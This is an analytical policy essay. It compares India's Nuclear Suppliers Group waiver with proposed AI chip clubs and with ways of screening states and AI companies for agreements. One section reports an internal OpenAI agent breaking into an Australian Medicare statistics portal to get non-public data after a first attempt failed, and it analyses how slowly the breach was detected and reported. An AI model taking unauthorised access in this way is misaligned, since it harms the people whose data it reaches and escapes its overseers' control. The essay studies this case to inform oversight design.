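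When members admitted China in 2004, they also gave it a say over India's later application. China may not be the only obstacle to India's membership. The News International's *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary, lists Switzerland and Austria among the states that held out in 2016 and says that Washington had less leverage than in 2008. Both countries had accepted the 2008 waiver for India. They may have seen membership as a bigger concession because it would give India a say over every later rule and applicant, while the waiver only changed what members could sell to it.

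India's admission would create the same problem for Pakistan, because India could then block it from joining. A draft set of criteria for states outside the NPT was meant to deal with this. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, new members would join a consensus on the merits of any later applicant from outside the NPT. They would also promise not to conduct nuclear tests and describe their policies on the treaty banning such tests, with no deadline for signing it.

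Such a promise removes the first newcomer's veto over the second, at least on paper. India could still argue that Pakistan's application lacked merit, and nobody could easily show that this was an excuse. A firmer solution would be to admit both on the same day, or to let only members that joined before either application vote on them. Members would be hard to persuade of the first option because of Pakistan's record. A network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Khan confessed in 2004.

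India's application to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group is still deadlocked after ten years. *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (Department of Atomic Energy, 2025) records a member of India's parliament asking in July 2025 whether the application was under consideration. The EurAsian Times (2026) described it as pending in February 2026. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), the group chair's report that May, covers control lists and outreach but does not mention new members. The last state to join was Serbia, in 2013.

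Governments that support India's membership still trade with India. According to ETV Bharat's *Uranium From Australia Will Boost India's Nuclear Energy Plans* (2026), Australia repeated its support for India's membership in July 2026 and completed the arrangements for long-term uranium exports under IAEA safeguards. China's veto therefore has little practical effect on India's power stations.

### Did India earn the exception?

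In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), Singh called the waiver a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials." India had turned a peaceful reactor to military use, so "impeccable" overstates its record. But its record on exports, which a suppliers' group has good reason to care about most, was much better than Pakistan's, and India had nothing comparable to the Khan network.

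India has broadly kept its commitments since. It has not tested a weapon since 1998, and its Additional Protocol came into force in 2014. Members have reported on their trade with India at every regular meeting, as required, according to the IAEA document.

Critics objected to the precedent. Many states had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for help with civilian technology, and India now received the technology while keeping its weapons. Squassoni called the decision a serious blow to the non-proliferation regime. Critics also worried that foreign fuel for civilian reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs.

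The evidence since 2008 supports each side only in part. Independent estimates put India's arsenal at about 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025, which fits the critics' fear. But estimates for Pakistan rose from about 60 to about 170 without a waiver, so India might well have built as many without one. India hasn't tested since 1998, but neither has Pakistan, so India's restraint is weak evidence that the waiver worked. India had also behaved in much the same way for a decade before 2008, and the waiver may only have rewarded that.

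Pakistan's diplomacy supports the critics more clearly. From 2009 it blocked negotiations on a treaty to end production of bomb material, arguing among other things that the Indian exception had shifted the balance in India's favour. India's readiness to negotiate such a treaty was one of the seven commitments, so the waiver made one of the conditions attached to it harder to fulfil. The waiver also weakened Washington's position when China announced the extra reactors for Pakistan, because the United States had just obtained an exception for its own partner.

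The rule on full-scope safeguards has survived better than critics of India's waiver feared. Pakistan and Israel have received no waiver, and no state has left the NPT in response to India's. The consensus rule that made India's waiver so hard to grant may also protect against a second.

India's commercial gains came more slowly than either side expected. The waiver left nuclear trade with India almost entirely to individual governments, and India signed many agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. But a 2010 Indian law exposed equipment suppliers to heavy liability for accidents, which kept foreign private companies away until a new law eased that liability, as ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026) reports. Nuclear power still supplies only about 3% of India's electricity.

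### A waiver for an AI power

The makers of advanced AI chips and of the machines that print them are as concentrated as nuclear suppliers were in 1975. A few governments could agree to sell only to states that open all their large data centres to inspectors, which would be the equivalent of full-scope safeguards. China would almost certainly refuse, since its military uses AI compute too. The club would then face the same choice that the nuclear suppliers faced over India.

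A waiver like India's would let members sell chips to China for civilian data centres that inspectors can visit. In exchange, China would separate those centres from its military ones, test its most capable models before release and apply the club's export rules to its own chips. The club would consult China about rule changes but give it no vote. China might accept this more readily than a limit on its own companies that it could not veto, because buyers routinely agree to conditions on imports.

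Such a deal could fail in the way a uranium deal can, with imports for civilian use freeing domestic supplies for military use. Suppose China has 100 units of its own computing power and uses 60 for civilian work and 40 for secret training. Members sell it 50 units for inspected civilian use. China can then move 50 of its own units to secret training, raising the total there to 90, while inspectors still find every imported chip in civilian use. To prevent this, the waiver would also have to put the original 60 civilian units under inspection, along with an agreed share of the chips China makes in future. India's separation plan did part of this by putting the 14 reactors under inspection, but it left India free to build new ones on the military side.

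The club could also make its own waiver temporary to avoid the loss of bargaining power that followed the Indian waiver. If chip sales needed fresh approval every two years, members could ask for better inspections as methods improved. But under a consensus rule, any member could end the trade by refusing to renew it, and China would have less reason to reorganise its data centres for such an uncertain reward. As a compromise, sales could continue unless inspectors reported a specified violation, such as an undeclared cluster above a certain size. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group left the consequences of an Indian nuclear test to later consultation. An AI club with a doubtful partner would do better to agree on the consequences of a violation in advance.

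The nuclear analogy is weaker for models than for chips. A reactor needs fuel for decades, so a supplier that regrets a sale can still cut off the uranium. Chips go on working after an embargo, but they wear out and fall behind newer ones within a few years. A model's parameters are a file, so a state that has a copy needs no further deliveries. A waiver that gave China access to members' best models would leave the members with nothing to withhold. Companies also hold most of the technology, and a developer can publish a model for anyone to download before a government has considered whether to require a licence.

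In 2008 India was mainly a buyer of nuclear technology, whereas China makes its own chips and publishes some of the most widely used AI models, so it could respond to strict terms by supplying the states that the club refuses. The nuclear group admitted China to avoid the same problem with nuclear exports. The United States, the nuclear group's most powerful member, spent three years pressing for India's exemption. It would also be the most powerful member of a chip club, but its policy on chip sales to China has gone back and forth. It tightened its controls from 2022, let Nvidia resume some sales in 2025, and restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026.

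The outsider could also be the United States. If European and Asian governments formed a club based on inspections and the United States refused to join, as it has refused to sign several recent AI declarations, they would have to decide whether to keep selling it Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips. Few would expect them to stop. They could still make a formal exception that required American developers to accept outside testing and report serious incidents but kept military projects closed to inspectors. The club would then get some commitments in return for goods its members would have sold anyway.

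## Whom to screen when private companies build frontier AI

Values, alliances and AI compute are traits of states, but companies built nearly all of the notable models of 2025. Members of a chip club could study White House policy closely before admitting the United States and still know little about what OpenAI or Anthropic planned to train next year.

When a government joins an AI agreement, its companies must carry out what it promises, so the promise depends on its control over them. Some governments may direct a developer by choosing its projects, so that the developer's plans are the government's own. Others let a company make its own plans but can restrain it, for instance by forbidding a release. A government may also be unable to see what a company is doing, which makes either power of little use until something goes wrong.

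An honest government can be a poor partner if it has weak control over its companies. Suppose a state passes the earlier hypothetical entry test, so that founders put the chance that it is cooperative at 75%. It has three frontier developers, each with a 20% chance of trying to break a training limit in a given year. If its government stops half of these attempts, all three companies comply in about 73% of years, so the probability of compliance is only 0.75 × 0.73, or 0.55. That is below the 0.6 the founders needed before cooperating. If the government stops nine attempts in ten, the probability rises to 0.71. Without better enforcement, the founders would have to be 97% sure that the government is cooperative to reach the same probability.

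### What Washington can stop

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

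Officials worried that users could bypass a safeguard that kept Fable 5 from finding flaws in software. Anthropic replied that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow problem, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Washington took a flagship product off the market in the week of its release, without a new law. But the order covered only the use of finished models, so Anthropic could still train its next one.

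The American government has had less success in directing Anthropic, which refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. LBC reports that the government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. So a private developer can also hinder a government with bad intentions, although that government may find a more willing supplier.

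Washington most lacks a regular view inside the companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, asks each company to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no agreed method of testing. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government what they find. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the terms as "police yourselves". The United States can restrain its developers forcefully once it notices a problem, but it depends largely on them to learn of one.

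### What Beijing controls

China requires staff on strategically important AI projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official permission to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Such limits used to apply mainly to state employees, university researchers, nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies. The Insider's *Китай ужесточает ограничения на выезд для AI-специалистов*, a Russian account of the same report, adds that officials consider a person's importance to the country's technological security as well as their job. Beijing also blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China that had moved to Singapore, and temporarily barred two of its founders from leaving the country.

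Beijing has been extending the same kind of control to models. In July officials discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models at meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Days later a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports.

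These measures restrict what leaves the country, but none shows that officials choose what DeepSeek trains. On the public evidence, China restrains its developers more tightly than the United States does but does not clearly direct them. That evidence is incomplete, because a minister can give a chief executive instructions in private. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which covers other countries, leaves out defence for a similar reason, since nobody can tell an unpublished rule from a missing one.

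The difference matters for Conjecture M2. If Beijing directs its developers, the agreement's founders need to judge only the leadership's intentions, but if it merely restrains them, the founders also have to judge the companies, as they do with the United States.

The two governments' export rules also cover nearly opposite things. Washington's June order applied to people who used a model over the internet, while China's proposal exempts online access and covers the transfer of the technology itself. Both sets of rules keep technology away from foreigners. The power to do that is no evidence that the same officials would let foreign inspectors into laboratories, as an AI agreement with inspections would require.

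### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the safety policy in which it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If the founders of an agreement had admitted the United States in January partly because its companies had such policies, they would have lost one of their reasons within weeks, without an election or a vote in Congress.

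In June Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, and in September its chief executive proposed the coordinated slowdown described earlier. These positions are consistent if Anthropic sees the race as a trust dilemma and would hold back only if its rivals did. It would then fail a test of whether it would pause on its own, but pass a test of whether it would pause alongside inspected rivals. But a company that had found its pledge too expensive could have made the same revision and given the same speeches.

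A single entry test goes out of date quickly under these conditions. If each of three developers had a 20% chance per year of weakening its safety policy, there would be a 26% chance that all three policies survived two years. The companies also compete, so if one weakened its policy, the others would have more reason to do the same.

A government can't control a company's intentions, but it can make them matter less by writing the promised conduct into law, which takes longer to undo than a company policy. An agreement could also require members to make their developers give six months' notice before weakening a safety policy. This delay would burden a company that expected to drop its policy under pressure much more than one that meant to keep it, so a company's response to the proposal would be evidence of its intentions.

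### The agent in the Medicare portal

Companies can cause harm that no one intended. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was an internal system without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence that they had seen patient records (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

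Documents tabled in Australia's parliament in November show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
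| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

Different rules would shorten different parts of this delay. Under the three-day notice period proposed earlier, Canberra would have heard by about 15 August, nearly four weeks sooner. That rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. To shorten that period, a member state would have to make developers monitor their agents as they run. Australia was responsible for the last nine days, most of which would have been avoided if each member state had a named official on call.

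Screening the American government before admitting it to an agreement would not have helped Australia. The two countries are allies, founders of Pax Silica and members of the network of AI safety institutes, and Australia had no reason to think that Washington wanted to break into Medicare. The warning came from OpenAI's security team, not from the American government. OpenAI later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

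Between rivals, such accidents would also make intentions harder to read. Suppose that in 10% of years a state's companies accidentally let an agent break into a foreign government's computers, whatever the state intends, and that an exploitative state also orders a break-in in 20% of years. A break-in would then lower the victim's trust from 0.5 to about 0.26. If accidents happened in half of all years, a break-in would lower trust only to about 0.45. Frequent accidents would make it easier for a government to hide deliberate hacking.

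### Testing the regulator

An agreement could account for private developers by admitting states according to their capacity to regulate those companies. Air travel has worked partly like this for decades. The UN's aviation body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits whether each country can properly oversee its airlines, airports and aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses foreign regulators rather than individual airlines, and can bar a country's airlines if its regulator fails. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) describes both examples.

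Assessors could ask whether a regulator can demand training records, send staff into a laboratory and stop a training run. They could also test the regulator by sending it an urgent warning and timing the reply.

States that fail such a test can usually fix the problem. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and ICAO declared the safety concern resolved. Offers of help could also distinguish governments that can't control their companies from those that don't want to. A poor country that lacks engineers has good reason to accept free training for its inspectors, and a government that turned it down would arouse suspicion.

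The test's main weakness is that it measures a government's power over developers but not its intentions. China's government might well score higher than the American one, since it already registers models and decides which engineers may travel. If it wanted to cheat, it could use the same powers to restrain every developer except the one working on its secret project. As with O'Keefe's coalition, qualifying would be a greater burden for a government that wants to race, but only if it did not already have a strong regulator.

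Written rules can also improve faster than conduct. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, evaluates whether national authorities carry out their written rules. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. An AI regulator would have the same trouble showing that it had prevented secret training runs.

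### Letting companies join

An agreement could instead admit the companies themselves. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to the UK government, which organised the summit with South Korea. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu, even though China's government did not join the statement that other governments issued at the same summit.

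The number of signatories later rose to 20, according to Longterm Wiki, and each was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in its 2025 review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve had signed the commitments, and none was Chinese. By that count, eight signatories had not published a qualifying framework.

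It is harder to say whether the twelve kept the promise not to build models that are too dangerous. The signatories never agreed on what level of risk should stop them, as Tech Monitor pointed out at the time. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it. Anthropic could therefore remove its commitment to pause, and no other signatory could show that this broke the Seoul text.

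Signing required very little of these companies and helped their reputations, so a careless company had much the same reason to sign as a careful one. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes this as a common failure of certification schemes, in which the symbol spreads without the practice it stands for. A company that let outside evaluators work inside its laboratories would give stronger evidence that it was careful, because evaluators would find more problems at a careless company.

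Membership deposits would be easier to enforce against companies than against states. Patell and Guest worried that a state with a decisive advantage might take its escrowed assets back by force. A company normally can't, and it is subject to courts, so an agreement could hold a large deposit from each developer under an ordinary contract and keep the money after a violation. The deposit would have to be very large to matter to companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

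Companies can also decline to join, and governments can override the commitments of those that join. Microsoft signed in Seoul, but its chief executive attended the White House ceremony in September 2026 without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul. If Beijing ordered Zhipu to abandon its promise, the other members could do little beyond removing its name from the list. Company membership is therefore less informative the more a government directs its developers.

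### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues propose screening states and using trade restrictions to influence companies. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, rather than firms, after checking that they had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those states.

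In one proposed version, a certified state would have to license three activities. Developers would need a licence for each frontier model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ computing operations, and would describe the project to their regulator before starting. Companies that trained with large amounts of compute would need a licence that depended on their security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for every chip they bought and report customers who trained frontier models.

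National regulators would inspect companies, so a company's secrets would stay with its own government. The organisation would inspect companies directly only for states that asked, which would help small countries that could not afford their own regulator. This would partly resolve the conflict between proving compliance and keeping secrets, but other members would have to trust the inspecting government. A state that directed a secret project through one of its companies would in effect be certifying its own compliance.

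In most agreements, punishing a violator takes political will, and each member would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that every member has already written them into its own law. Members would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the agreement. They warn that the arrangement could unravel if a member with a large market left.

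Whether certification distinguishes cooperative states from exploitative ones would depend on how many states had joined. Suppose that selling AI-based goods abroad is worth 10 to a state, and that avoiding the standards is worth 2 to a cooperative state and 6 to an exploitative one. The cooperative state joins once certified countries make up more than 20% of its export market, and the exploitative one once they make up more than 60%. Between those shares, only the cooperative state joins, so certification distinguishes the two. Above 60%, both join, so the scheme restrains the exploitative state but no longer identifies it.

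Access to foreign markets is the weakest incentive for the states that matter most. The United States and China have enormous home markets, and an exploitative state that valued foreign sales at only 5 would stay out even if every other country had joined. Import rules are also hard to apply to software, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, and especially to open models. China's proposed controls might help, because they would make developers register open releases. If Beijing shared that register, importing states would at least know which models it had approved.

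The proposal covers only civilian AI and leaves military projects to separate agreements. Its rules concentrate on approving new models and controlling access to them after release, so it would also need an addition to deal with the Medicare breach. OpenAI's agent was internal, and a licence for the model behind it would not necessarily have required anyone to monitor the agent during tests.

Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the leading AI states were beginning to regulate and would probably adopt licensing or something close to it. In the autumn of 2026 Washington was relying on a voluntary accord, so an assessor would have had no federal licences to examine. Officials in Beijing had plenty of power, but an assessor could not have known whether they would use it against a project their leaders wanted. Under a strict reading of the standard, certified countries would have to stop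 importing products built on American models as well as Chinese ones. European governments, whose economies already depend on American software, would probably lower the standard before banning those imports.
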